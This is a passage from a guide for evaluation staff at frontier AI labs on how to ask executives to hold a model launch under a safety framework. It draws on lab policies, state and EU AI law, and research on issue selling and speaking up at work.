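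After the filing, an employee could also ask Anthropic whether any existing model now counts as "highly capable" under its policy. A model counts if the company concludes that it crosses this same threshold, and a heavily redacted Risk Report covering such a model must go to an outside reviewer. The filing doesn't settle the question because it was about expected progress, not a particular model. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of interpreting the policy, could answer yes or no.

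Evidence near a threshold needs exact numbers. Anthropic's August report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. According to Zinner, METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, had access to the unredacted version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, although Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned the other way. Both figures are accurate, but a leader would probably react quite differently to "1.97" than to "less than 2".

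The standard of proof matters too. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in a model called Astra. When the condition is that a capability can't be ruled out, an employee only has to show that the tests have failed to exclude it, not that the model is dangerous.

The lead then has to find out who can decide. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say on risk assessments and the deployment plans that depend on them. Some decisions to go ahead rest on marginal risk, the argument that a company's models add little danger because rivals' models already pose much the same risk. If such an argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the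 Risk Report. An executive there who answers a concern with "everyone else has released this already" may therefore be giving a reason that requires approval from the board and the Trust.

The request should include the last date on which a decision could still change the outcome. The lead should also state what evidence would show the concern to be mistaken. This makes the request easier to take seriously and prevents a later argument about what a new test result means. The lead should ask for only one decision, because a leader who is asked in one message for a delay, two new hires and a review of testing practices can grant just the review and feel that they have responded.

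### When the law adds force

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, made some of these promises legally binding. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that developers covered by the law must publish a framework, and must post a report before they release a new frontier model. Kodama and Chen's guide for laboratory staff, *Frontier AI safety regulations* (2026), adds that large developers must follow the framework they publish. Large developers are companies with revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model using at least 10^26 computing operations. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation for failing to follow their own framework or for making prohibited false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

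A fine of that size would not worry a company with billions in revenue. The law probably helps the lead more by bringing in the company's lawyers. A product executive can treat a missed safety promise as a matter of judgement, but is less likely to ignore a possible violation without consulting them.

However, the law may not cover the document that the lead has been reading. OpenAI's official framework under California law is its *Frontier Governance Framework*, not the better-known Preparedness Framework. OpenAI (2026) explained when it published the document in May 2026 that the Preparedness Framework also includes internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements. Anthropic likewise published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 in December 2025.

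The lead should therefore look for the clause in both documents. If it is in the legal framework, launching without the safeguard could be a violation. If it is only in the voluntary one, the launch might break a company commitment but not the law, although a public claim to be following the policy could still be misleading. Kodama and Chen list violations of a developer's "published safety policy" as an example of non-compliance, but they wrote before OpenAI published its second document and do not discuss companies that have two. The lead should ask a lawyer before calling the launch illegal.

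The EU's AI Act applies to companies that used at least 10^25 operations to train a model deployed in the EU, unless the AI Office gives them a waiver. Most leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have signed a Code of Practice that sets out how to comply. Signatories have had to follow it since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. The Code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days with a model before release. A lead who received the model two weeks before launch could cite this recommendation even if the test results were reassuring.

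New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Kodama and Chen describe it as similar to the California law, but with more detailed frameworks and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents instead of 15 days. Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027.

### The request written out

Suppose the lead writes on Monday 4 May and the launch is on Friday 22 May. The clause numbers and scores are invented. The lead could write to the chief executive:

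> Please decide by Friday 8 May whether we will hold the 22 May launch until the misuse safeguard works. Under section 4.2 of our safety framework (version 3, now in force), we will not release a model that scores above 60 on this test without that safeguard. The model scored 71. The safeguard is unfinished, but the engineers could finish it in 12 days with two more people. After Sunday 10 May, it will be too late to finish it by the launch date. I may be wrong about the score. A repeat test ends on Thursday, and if the new score is below 60 and we find a fault in the first run, I will withdraw this request. Section 4.5 lets you accept an equivalent safeguard. If you do, please record what it is and why it is equivalent. If you need longer to decide, please reply with a date.

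The chief executive can say yes, say no or ask for more time, and each answer leaves a record. If the first test and the repeat test score on opposite sides of the threshold, the matter will still be open, so the lead has promised to withdraw the request only after finding out what went wrong the first time.

If the chief executive replies in conversation, the lead can send a short note afterwards: "I understood that the launch will go ahead under section 4.5 with the substitute safeguard. Please correct me if that's wrong."

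A vaguer message might feel more comfortable to send:

> I have some safety concerns about whether we're fully ready for the launch. Some of the recent results were worrying, and I think we should make sure we're meeting our commitments. I'm happy to discuss this whenever you have time.

Everything in it is true, but the lead mentions neither the clause nor the missing safeguard. A busy executive could reply "Thanks, this is really important, let's keep a close eye on it" and would have done everything the lead asked. The lead also sets no deadline, so if no answer comes, they cannot tell whether the executive has refused, forgotten or not yet read it. Three weeks later, both could honestly remember that the lead had raised safety concerns and the company had listened.

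### When the wording is met but the risk remains

Leaders could meet the exact request without reducing the danger, for instance by accepting a weak substitute as "equivalent", calling the launch a limited preview instead of a release, or amending section 4.2 before 22 May.

Anthropic's review of its first year under its original policy, published in October 2024, shows that the clearest breach can differ from the most important one. The company had finished one set of evaluations three days after the required three-month interval. It judged that this posed minimal risk and extended the interval to six months, partly to avoid rushed testing. Some evaluations had also lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's best performance, so they could have underestimated its abilities. Anthropic thought the risk of a large underestimate was low. An employee looking for an undeniable breach would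 have chosen the delay, even though a weak test could hide a dangerous capability and a three-day delay probably would not.

The reverse can also happen. METR thought that Anthropic's models might have crossed the research threshold by July, but agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Crossing a threshold is a reason to examine a model more closely, and the results are sometimes reassuring.

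The lead can guard against a purely formal answer by adding a sentence about the danger itself, such as "Even with the substitute, someone could still get past the filter by splitting a request into harmless-looking parts." The lead can then ask the decision-maker to record how much risk would remain. Anthropic's policy gives this request some support, because the company must use its Risk Reports to analyse the risk left after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it.

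Sometimes no clause covers the danger. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the release of its latest model in November 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the classifiers meant to block misuse did not yet meet the standard he believed more capable models need. In the essay announcing the delay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he described the company's recent steps as voluntary and said he hoped to formalise them over time. Anthropic had already clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. An employee there can therefore ask for a delay that no clause requires, but has to make the case from the danger alone.

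## Framing the concern

The chief executive now has a specific request to answer, but the evaluation lead still has to frame it by choosing which reason to emphasise. The lead could open with the cost of withdrawing a model after launch, the people the model might harm or the words of section 4.2.

### What hospital managers thought had worked

In *Moves That Matter* (2001), Dutton, Ashford and two colleagues compared the 1993 theory of issue selling with what managers said they had done. They asked 42 middle managers at a non-profit hospital to describe successful and unsuccessful attempts to direct senior managers' attention to an issue, and collected 82 accounts. The issues included outdated practices, budgets and the safety of staff and patients. As MIT Sloan Management Review's *Issue Selling in the Organization* recounts, the researchers sorted what the managers did into three groups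 of moves:

- Packaging moves include arguing in the style of a business plan and connecting the issue to other issues and goals.
- Involvement moves bring in peers and superiors, formally or informally.
- Process moves include using formal channels, learning about the issue before trying to sell it, and judging when to persist.

Dutton and colleagues concluded that a seller making these moves also needs to know who has influence in the organisation, whom the issue will affect, how people there normally raise issues, and what the leaders are trying to achieve. An evaluation lead who mostly talks to other researchers may know few of these things about the people who set launch dates.

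The accounts show what the managers believed separated their successes from their failures, and the managers may have been wrong. A manager who thinks business plans win arguments will probably remember the business plan behind a success and blame a failure on something else. The accounts also all came from one hospital. But the researchers asked about failures as well as successes, which gives some basis for comparison.

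A frame can attract attention to an issue and still harm the person who raises it, so Dutton and Ashford's 1993 theory measured success by both leaders' attention and the seller's credibility. According to Psych Safety's *Selling Issues to Top Management*, they proposed that calling an issue top management's responsibility would attract attention but put the seller's credibility at risk. Bundling it with other issues would give safety in numbers but make the message less succinct. The risk to credibility is probably smaller for the evaluation lead, because the framework already specifies who must decide. "Section 4.5 gives you this decision" sounds less presumptuous than "this is your responsibility", although both assign the matter to the chief executive.

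### A threat or an opportunity

Jane Dutton and Susan Jackson argued in 1987 that managers sort unclear issues into categories such as "threat" and "opportunity", then respond partly to the category. Opportunities seem positive and controllable, with something to gain, while threats seem negative and harder to control, with something to lose. If they were right, two descriptions of the same event could lead managers to different decisions.

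Much of the practical advice favours framing an issue as an opportunity. In the University of Michigan's *Seven steps to selling your idea to the boss*, Ashford and Detert tell managers to present an idea as a positive opportunity, not as a response to a threat. Ashford says managers who use the tactics in the article have greater success than those who don't. The tactics may work, or managers who are already persuasive and well connected may be more likely to use them.

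Environmental issues are a useful comparison because they often involve harm to people outside the company. In *Individual Environmental Initiative*, Andersson and Bateman (2000) surveyed and interviewed 132 self-described environmental champions in US businesses and compared their successful episodes with their failed ones. The results supported a framework in which success depends on identifying an issue, packaging it and selling it. This is evidence that packaging matters, but it came from people who had volunteered as champions and who judged their own efforts. It is also too general to show that a warning should always be framed as an opportunity.

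Vacquier and colleagues classed 19 of the 42 cases from their interviews as risks and 22 as opportunities, and left one unclassified. The sellers said leaders recognised the importance of 18 of the 19 risks and 19 of the 22 opportunities. There were too few failures for the difference to mean much, and the labels describe the issues more than the words anyone used. Still, the results don't support the idea that managers ignore warnings unless someone frames them positively. The successful warnings included one from a chief nuclear engineer about construction equipment that did not meet requirements.

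One agri-food manager in the same study did present a threat as an opportunity. His company risked losing a market in Russia, and he presented a plan to keep growing there by offering customers more competitive prices. This framing was honest because there really was something to gain. But if the lead called a missing misuse safeguard "an opportunity to lead the industry on safety", the obligation would sound optional, because leaders can pass up an opportunity without breaking a promise.

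The lead can avoid that problem by borrowing only one part of the opportunity frame, the sense that leaders can control the outcome. Dutton and Ashford proposed that an issue attracts more attention when it seems within top management's power to resolve. If the lead says, "The engineers can finish in 12 days with two more people," the chief executive has something to do and still learns that the company is about to release a model it promised to hold back.

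### Money, morals and the company's own values

People who care about a problem for moral reasons often talk about money when they raise it at work. *Crafting social issues at work* (Sonenshein, 2006) used an experimental design to collect statements about social issues, and found that people's public language was more economic and less normative (concerned with right and wrong) than their private understanding. The Stanford Social Innovation Review (2007) adds that people played down the moral side most when speaking to someone who had higher status or was less interested in corporate responsibility, and both could be true of a chief executive.

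Mayer (2016) calls this "moral muteness" and cites earlier research in which managers did the same when trying to influence employees. An evaluation lead and a chief executive who are both worried about people outside the company could therefore spend a whole meeting discussing customer retention. Each might leave thinking the other cares only about revenue.

In *The money or the morals?*, Mayer, Ashford and colleagues (2019) found across three field surveys and a scenario experiment that moral language was more influential than economic language, especially when employees connected it with the organisation's values or mission. In slides about an earlier stage of the research, covering five studies, Mayer reported that the business case had no effect and the moral case only sometimes helped. The most persuasive version was a moral case that fitted the organisation's values. The researchers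 asked employees which arguments they used and managers how effective the appeals were, so employees were not judging their own effectiveness.

The effect does not look very large. Mayer's chart of how moral language and fit combined runs only from 5 to 6, so the average ratings differed by at most about one point. Wording can help, but it probably won't persuade a leader who has strong reasons to refuse.

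Mayer and colleagues found that the right moral language made managers expect to feel guilty if they did nothing, but did not find that it worked by inspiring them to do good. Michigan Ross, the business school where Mayer teaches, quotes him as saying that this anticipated guilt motivates managers to devote resources to an issue. The lead may therefore achieve less with a speech about the company's noble mission than with a plain statement of what the chief executive would be responsible for if the launch went ahead.

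These researchers studied issues such as protecting the environment, expanding health care and reducing poverty, where an employee usually asks the company to do extra good. The evaluation lead is asking the company not to expose people to a danger it would create. That is a stronger moral claim, but holding back a major product may cost far more than a typical social programme. Nobody in these studies had to choose between a company value and a major product launch, so the effect could be larger or smaller for the lead.

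A published safety framework partly supplies the link with the company's values. In an article by Rice Business, Sonenshein advises employees to listen closely to what their company says about its values, both internally and publicly, and to echo it. A framework is an unusually specific statement of this kind. But a clause that bars release above a score of 60 may not give a reason for the limit. The lead should look for the sentence that explains the rule, perhaps in the framework's introduction, and quote the two together, because the chief executive may otherwise treat the matter as paperwork.

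The lead also has to check that the company still holds the value. An Anthropic employee who cited the promise the company withdrew in February would be relying on something it had publicly reconsidered. It may be better to appeal to the listener's own words. For example, the employee could ask Dario Amodei whether the standard behind November's delay also applies to this launch.

Even then, the two people may have different moral priorities. The lead may be thinking of strangers the model could harm, while the chief executive may sincerely believe that letting less careful companies get ahead is the greater moral danger. Experiments on political persuasion show that people tend to argue from their own values, although arguments that appeal to the other side's values usually persuade better. Repeating the concern about strangers more forcefully probably won't help. The lead could instead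 say, "We justify being at the frontier by saying we're more careful than the others. If we skip our own safeguard, that justification gets weaker."

Moral language also has drawbacks. *The Problem with Morality*, a review of research, warns that moralising an issue can impede progress and deepen divisions, with vaccination and genetically modified food among its examples. It also points out that people stigmatise those who transgress morally. An executive who hears that a launch is morally wrong may think the lead sees them as a bad person, and defend themselves instead of discussing the safeguard. It is safer to make the moral claim about the decision and the people it affects, not the executive's character.

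### Challenging a plan or supporting a policy

A manager may judge the employee who speaks up as well as the message. In *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up*, Burris (2012) compared challenging voice, which aims to change accepted policies or practices, with supportive voice, which aims to defend them. The Institute for Public Relations' *Upward Communication* describes his three studies.

| Study | Participants | What Burris found |
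|---|---|---|
| Survey | 281 restaurant managers and their supervisors | Employees who used supportive voice got better ratings, while those who used challenging voice were more often rated poor performers |
| Reading experiment | 45 business students and working professionals acting as managers | Challengers seemed less loyal, more threatening and worse at their jobs, and participants were less likely to accept their ideas |
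| Team experiment | 51 teams of four undergraduates deciding how to supply a bookstore chain's new music department | Challenging voice went with lower performance ratings and less endorsement from leaders |

The survey alone could not show that challenging a superior lowers a person's ratings. Supervisors may have disliked some managers for other reasons, and those managers may then have found more to object to. The reading experiment makes that explanation less likely, because the participants knew the employee only from the written material. But 45 people is a small sample, and neither the business students nor the undergraduates faced the consequences of their decisions. The main reason to take the finding seriously is that it appeared in three quite different settings.

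The launch request fits both of Burris's categories. It challenges the launch date, which many people have spent months working towards, but it supports the safety framework, which is also company policy. The lead could truthfully say either "I think we should postpone the launch" or "I want to make sure we keep section 4.2 when we launch." If Burris's results carry over, the second wording should make the lead seem more loyal and the chief executive more willing to consider the request.

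But leaders decide for themselves what counts as the existing policy. A chief executive who sees the launch date as the real commitment and the framework as background will still hear a challenge, however supportive the wording. A supportive opening can also hide the request. If the lead says only that they want to help the company keep to section 4.2, the chief executive can agree without realising that this may mean missing 22 May. The next sentence therefore has to state the consequence, such as "That means holding the launch if the safeguard isn't working."

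### How direct to be

Hints are tempting when a message challenges someone powerful. The lead might ask, "Have we thought about how the safeguard timeline fits with the launch?" and hope that the chief executive works out the concern. CUHK Business School's *Say what you need to say* explains that a direct challenge may threaten a manager's position, but it is easier to understand and gets the manager to spend more time thinking about the issue.

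In *Say it as it is* (2018), Lam, Lee and Sui tested these arguments in an experiment and two field studies, comparing explicit suggestions for change with questions and hints. Managers endorsed direct suggestions more often when the speaker was credible in the two US studies, and when the speaker was polite in the third study, in China.

The researchers found each effect in a different country, so the difference could come from the country, the workplace or how they ran each study. The studies therefore do not establish that Americans care about credibility and Chinese managers about manners. A more modest reading is that directness helps when something else about the speaker makes it less threatening. The outcome measured was again endorsement, not change.

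The lead can be direct and polite in the same message, for example by saying, "I know how hard the team has worked towards 22 May. I'm asking you to hold the launch until the safeguard works." Politeness is a problem only when it softens the request so much that the chief executive can't tell the lead is asking for a delay.

A sender is also more credible on some claims in a message than on others. An evaluation lead who ran the test can state the score of 71 bluntly. The estimate that the engineers need 12 days relies on someone else's expertise, so the lead should say whose estimate it is. If the lead states both with equal confidence and the engineering estimate turns out to be wrong, the chief executive may start to doubt the test result as well.

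### Whether to bring a solution

Most advice on raising problems, including Ashford and Detert's seven steps, tells people to bring a solution. Dutton and Ashford were more cautious in 1993. They proposed that people are more likely to raise an issue when they have a solution to attach to it, but added that attaching one may not always be best.

Steven Whiting and colleagues examined this more directly in three laboratory studies in 2012. They varied whether the message recommended a solution and whether its tone was positive or negative. They also varied the speaker's expertise and trustworthiness, the timing, and whether the organisation's norms favoured speaking up. Participants then rated the speaker's job performance. At least one feature of the message, one of the speaker and one of the setting affected the ratings. Most of these effects were indirect, depending on whether raters liked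 the speaker, thought the speaker meant well and found the comment constructive.

Whiting and colleagues measured the speaker's reputation, not whether anyone solved the problem. If offering a solution helps the lead's reputation, as these results suggest, it may do so by showing that the lead wants the launch to go well. Even an imperfect or incomplete engineering plan could show that.

A proposal can also do harm. Suppose the lead wants to seem constructive and suggests a limited preview for 500 customers without being sure it would be safe. The chief executive accepts at once. The lead has now helped design a way around the safeguard and will find it awkward to object later. The lead should offer only options they would be content to see leaders choose, because leaders will often prefer the easiest one.

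Two options would be enough here. The company could assign two more people now and probably keep the date, or keep the current team and launch later. Either option would produce a working safeguard. If the chief executive wants a third option, the lead can ask the engineers to assess it before the lead gives an opinion.

### The launch request in three frames

The three messages below use the same invented facts and the same deadline for a decision. The first is a business case:

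> If we assign two more people this week, the engineers expect to finish the misuse safeguard in time for 22 May. If we launch without it, we may have to withdraw the model after customers have built products on it, which would probably cost us more than a delay. Please decide by Friday 8 May whether to assign them, and whether we'll hold the launch if the safeguard is late.

This suits the head of product or the finance chief, who think about staff, dates and customers all day and can move people between projects. The weak point is the word "probably", because the lead is an expert on evaluations and may know little about what a withdrawal would cost. If the finance chief has better numbers, the conversation will move to costs, the lead's weakest subject. A leader could also assign the two engineers without answering the question about holding the launch.

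The second message gives the moral reason:

> We wrote our framework so that people outside the company wouldn't be harmed because we rushed. This model scored 71 on the misuse test, and our limit is 60 for a model without a working safeguard. If someone uses the model to hurt people, those people will have had no say in our launch date. Please decide by Friday 8 May whether we'll hold the 22 May launch until the safeguard works.

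The best audience for this version is a founder or chief executive who often describes safety as the company's purpose. If the framework does give that reason, this version has the link to the company's own values that Mayer and colleagues found persuasive. The lead has to be careful not to claim too much. A score of 71 means only that the model crossed a threshold, and a message suggesting that people will be hurt would be easy to dismiss as alarmist. One health-sector interviewee in Vacquier and colleagues' study made a similar appeal, saying that in public health "it is not our interests that count". The interviewee regretted having gone to the research director without figures or graphs.

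The third message relies on compliance:

> Section 4.2 of our framework bars us from releasing a model that scores above 60 on the misuse test without a working safeguard. This model scored 71 and the safeguard is unfinished. Unless you accept an equivalent safeguard under section 4.5, launching on 22 May would break our framework. Please decide by Friday 8 May whether we'll hold the launch.

If the concern is framed as a breach of the framework, the general counsel, or whoever interprets the framework, will know how to handle it. This framing needs no forecast of harm or cost, and it is the easiest to present as supportive because it defends an existing rule. But if a lawyer finds a way to satisfy the wording, or leaders amend it, the argument no longer holds, even though the model is just as dangerous.

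The lead may need to speak to several of these people, and they will discuss what they heard. If the finance chief heard only about costs and the general counsel only about a breach, each may wonder what the lead really wants. Several of Vacquier and colleagues' interviewees preferred to test early versions of an issue aloud because inconsistent written accounts could damage its credibility. A lead who changes the emphasis for each listener should still give everyone the same core facts and ask for the same decision.

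A combination is probably best for the chief executive, who has to answer for money, mission and rules. The lead could start with the clause, add one sentence on why the company wrote it, and then explain how to finish the safeguard. None of the researchers tested this exact order, but it ties the moral reason to something the company has already said and puts the cost after the obligation.

### Does a business case give too much away?

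Some people object to making any business case for safety. By arguing that the safeguard will save money, the lead seems to accept that the company should install it only if it does. That concession could later weaken the case for the safeguard, because the expected savings can change.

Suppose that holding the launch would cost the company $6 million. Launching without the safeguard carries a 5 percent chance that the company will have to withdraw the model, at a cost of $200 million. Assume for simplicity that the safeguard would remove this risk.

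Expected cost of launching without the safeguard = 0.05 × $200 million = $10 million

Delaying the launch is therefore better by $4 million, and the business case for delay succeeds. A week later, a competitor announces a similar product, and the cost of delay rises to $15 million. The same reasoning now favours launching by $5 million, although the model is no safer for the people it might harm.

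The estimate of risk is just as fragile. If a delay costs $6 million, the case for waiting holds only if the chance of a withdrawal is above 3 percent, since 3 percent of $200 million is $6 million. It would be hard to show that the chance is 5 percent rather than 2 percent. Adding the maximum fine for one violation of California's SB 53 would change the result by at most $1 million. Harm to outsiders counts in this calculation only if the company eventually pays for it.

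The usual reply is that leaders will consider costs whatever the lead says. An employee who refuses to discuss them may look naive, and may leave the estimate to someone who would prefer to launch. A safeguard also protects people equally well whatever the reasons for installing it. If a financial argument gets two more engineers onto the project by Friday, the lead may reasonably be glad to have used it.

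This reply is weakened by mixed evidence that business arguments work. The hospital managers thought the logic of a business plan helped, but they were recalling their own efforts, and Mayer reported no effect for the business case in his studies. Those studies were about social issues, and a company may care more about the cost of withdrawing its main product. Even so, the lead could make the concession and get little in return.

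The objection is right about whether to install the safeguard, but much less persuasive about how to do it. The lead can separate these questions: "Under our framework, we can't release this model until the safeguard works. The cheapest way to get there is two more people for 12 days." If a competitor then makes delay more expensive, the request for staff becomes more urgent, but the release requirement doesn't change.

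## Choosing whom to tell, when and in what setting

The evaluation lead could send the request to the chief executive in a private message on Monday, pass it up through their boss, or read it aloud to twenty people at the launch review two weeks later. Each approach would probably get a different response, even if the wording were the same.

### Reading whether leaders will listen

Before raising an issue, managers look for signs that it will get a hearing. In the first study in *Reading the wind* (Dutton, Ashford and colleagues, 1997), middle managers described what made conditions good or bad for selling a strategic issue. The good signs they named most often were top managers' willingness to listen and a supportive culture. The bad signs were fear of negative consequences, downsizing and uncertainty.

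The second study was about image risk, the danger that raising an issue will make the seller look bad. Managers thought this risk was high when a seller broke the organisation's norms for raising issues, left themselves politically exposed, or had a distant relationship with top management. An evaluation lead who has met the chief executive only twice has a distant relationship with top management. The lead may also break the company's norms by going directly to the chief executive, if people there normally raise launch problems through a project manager.

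For *Out on a climb*, Ashford, Rothbard and colleagues (1998) surveyed more than a thousand female managers about a more sensitive subject, their willingness to raise gender-equity issues at work. They analysed the answers with structural equation modelling, which checks how well a proposed chain of causes fits the data. Women were more willing to speak when they felt the organisation supported them and when they had a warm, trusting relationship with the decision-makers. Both made success seem more likely and the risk to their image seem smaller. Norms that encouraged people to raise issues also helped, by reducing the image risk.

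Individual differences did not predict willingness to speak up. If the lead thinks "I'm not the sort of person who does this", the obstacle may be the company instead. But a survey can't establish cause, and women who already meant to speak up may have judged their organisations more kindly as a result.

*Red Light, Green Light* (Dutton, Ashford and colleagues, 2002) gives better evidence of cause because it includes an experiment. The researchers first asked which cues women noticed when they considered raising a gender-equity issue. The cues included demographic patterns, the qualities of top management and how exclusive the culture was. When the researchers varied these cues, an exclusive culture had the strongest effect on willingness to speak. A rough equivalent at an AI company might be a culture in which evaluators learn about launch decisions only after the product team has made them.

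All these researchers measured what sellers believed or how willing they were to speak, not whether leaders would have listened. A bad sign is therefore weak evidence that speaking up will fail. Some bad signs are nearly always present. A company about to release a powerful new model is bound to be uncertain about many things, and a lead who waits for a calmer period may wait until after the launch.

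Reading the context can become an excuse for silence, because the lead can always find another reason to hold back, such as a curt remark from the chief executive or a colleague's cancelled project. To guard against this, the lead can name one realistic sign that would be good enough to go ahead. A lead who can't think of one has probably already decided to stay quiet and is looking for reasons. It is safer to let the signs influence whom the lead tells, the wording or the time of day, but not whether someone with the power to hold the launch finds out.

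### How receptive OpenAI and Anthropic are now

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios on 24 November that many employees no longer believe the two companies can safely release their most powerful internal models. Mills drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. Some insiders thought researchers could work out how to control these models, while others wanted the companies to stop training new ones. Several employees felt that executives no longer understood how severe the risks were, and staff feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

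The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks* (2026) retold this as a split between rank-and-file researchers and executives, based on more than 20 interviews. The split is less clear in the original, because Mills also quoted leaders who shared the researchers' fears. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development. Anthropic's alignment lead had written in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe".

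Two dozen sources are enough to show that some employees at both companies have this worry, but not how many. People who describe internal debates to a reporter are probably more worried or frustrated than their colleagues, and some of the sources worked elsewhere.

A leader who worries in public may still refuse to delay a launch. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers who see a race they cannot safely slow on their own and want governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint. An executive with this view could agree with everything the lead says about the danger and launch anyway, reasoning that one company's delay would change little. The lead can accept that argument about the industry and still ask the executive for an answer about one missing safeguard.

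Investors add to the pressure. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported in early September that OpenAI and Anthropic were trying to convince Wall Street that they were growing fast while assuring governments that their models did not pose unacceptable risks. Anthropic has since gone public.

Leaders' decisions about releases are better evidence of their receptivity than their statements. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some work on its Astra model in August, possibly the first time a leading laboratory had publicly slowed a model specifically because of cyber concerns. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that it would soon release Astra broadly but at first limit the most powerful cyber capabilities to trusted testers. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) adds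 that both companies had released models to selected partners first and slowed some releases, though neither was stopping. In November, an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for a recent model to allow for more security.

Leaders at both companies can therefore change their plans, usually by delaying or limiting something rather than cancelling it. The evaluation lead is asking for a change of about that size. However, none of these reports shows that an employee's warning caused the change.

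### Finding someone who can act

For *Speaking Up to Higher-Ups* (2010), Detert and Treviño interviewed 89 employees of a multinational high-tech company about what made speaking up seem risky or futile. They chose two manufacturing and two research and development units that had scored very differently on a company survey about speaking up. The interviewees blamed "skip-level leaders", two to five levels above them, nearly as often as their immediate bosses.

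According to Psych Safety's *Speaking Up to Higher-Ups*, a summary of the study, futility outweighed fear by about 1.8 to 1 when people talked about their immediate bosses. They expected these bosses to be unable to act. Fear was the larger problem with skip-level leaders, and people who thought it futile to approach them expected them to lack interest rather than power. Much of the fear was nearly automatic deference to rank and had little to do with anything the leader had done.

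The lead can find out whether the boss is able to act by asking, "Can you hold the launch or move two engineers?" The chief executive's interest is harder to judge from a distance, and a general fear of senior people is a poor guide to it.

The most influential level of leadership also differed between units, with plant directors mattering most in manufacturing and divisional leaders in research and development. Detert and Treviño propose that the most influential leaders are those with the power to resolve a unit's key uncertainties. In the launch example, they would be whoever sets the date and whoever rules on the framework.

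In *Voice Flows to and around Leaders*, Detert, Burris and colleagues (2013) looked at how people choose whom to tell. They asked 117 managers and professionals, all former executive MBA students, to describe specific times they had spoken up to a boss, to a manager outside their chain of command and to a coworker.

| What the accounts showed | Direct boss | Another manager | Coworker |
|---|---|---|---|
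| The listener controlled the resources or the decision | 50% | 37% | 21% |
| The listener could influence others to act | 25% | 23% | 2% |
| The issue went beyond the speaker's own unit | 6% | 58% | 21% |
| The speaker had already discussed it with someone else | 46% | 70% | 11% |

The last row covers only accounts in which the order of conversations was clear. The first two rows count only what people mentioned, so they don't show that half of all bosses lacked power. Still, the pattern fits the launch example, where the conflict involves evaluation, engineering and product. People most often took issues of that breadth to another manager, and they prepared more carefully before doing so.

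In a second study, Detert and colleagues asked 801 employees at 93 branches of nine credit unions whom they spoke up to. Senior executives rated each branch's performance about a year later. Branches did better when more people spoke up to the branch manager, whether those people worked at that branch or another. They did worse when employees mostly shared their ideas with each other, or took them to one or two popular colleagues who had no more power than they did. How often people spoke to the manager did not predict performance.

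Detert and colleagues did not find that a branch suffered when its employees took their ideas to managers elsewhere, although they had expected it to. This is mildly reassuring for a lead who wants to approach the head of product but worries that doing so would harm the evaluation team.

The study is a limited guide to safety warnings because the researchers asked about ideas for improvement and measured branch performance, not whether anyone fixed a particular problem. Poor performance could also have led to more talk among coworkers, rather than the reverse, because employees of a struggling branch have more to complain about. Detert and colleagues reduced this problem by accounting for how well managers and employees were already performing, but could not eliminate it.

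Talking to coworkers is still good preparation. When people had discussed an issue with someone before taking it to their boss, they had spoken to a coworker in 89 percent of cases. But if three colleagues agree over lunch that the launch date is a problem, the lead may feel that the concern is out in the open and stop there, even though nobody at the table can change the date.

The lead has too little time to go up one level at a time, which is the usual way to avoid offending anyone. Suppose the lead tells the boss on Monday 4 May and waits three days for a reply, then tells the boss's boss on Thursday and waits three more. The chief executive would hear on Sunday 10 May, the last day two extra engineers could start and still finish by launch.

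The lead would do better to tell the boss in the morning and the chief executive in the afternoon. The lead could say, "Section 4.5 leaves this decision to the chief executive, so I'm sending this today. I wanted you to see it first and tell me if anything is wrong." This lets the boss correct mistakes and avoids a surprise, which lowers the risk to the lead's image from breaking a norm. The head of engineering should get the same message that day, because the extra people would have to come from engineering. If the boss asks for a delay, the lead can reasonably wait a few hours to check a number, but not a week.

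### In private or at the launch review

There are good arguments that raising a concern in public could make a manager respond better or worse. Under what the Rotterdam School of Management (RSM) calls the accountability perspective, witnesses may make it harder for a manager to ignore a good point. Under what it calls the image management perspective, a manager who hears about a problem in front of other people may worry about looking incompetent and defend the current plan.

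In *Keeping It Between Us* (2021), Sofya Isaakyan and colleagues found that managers tended to put their image first, so they were less likely to endorse a point when an employee raised it publicly. One of the researchers, Subrahmaniam Tangirala, advises that employees will probably succeed more often in private, according to his business school, Maryland Smith (2021). Managers' reactions also depended on their relationship with the employee, so they could miss what people outside their inner circle had to tell them. An evaluation lead who rarely deals with the chief executive is likely to be outside that circle.

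At a launch review, for example, the lead might ask the chief executive in front of twenty people whether they know that the model has crossed a threshold. The chief executive doesn't know, and the easiest reply is that the team has everything under control. After saying so in public, the chief executive will find it harder to postpone the launch the next day. It would have been much easier to say "I hadn't seen that" in private.

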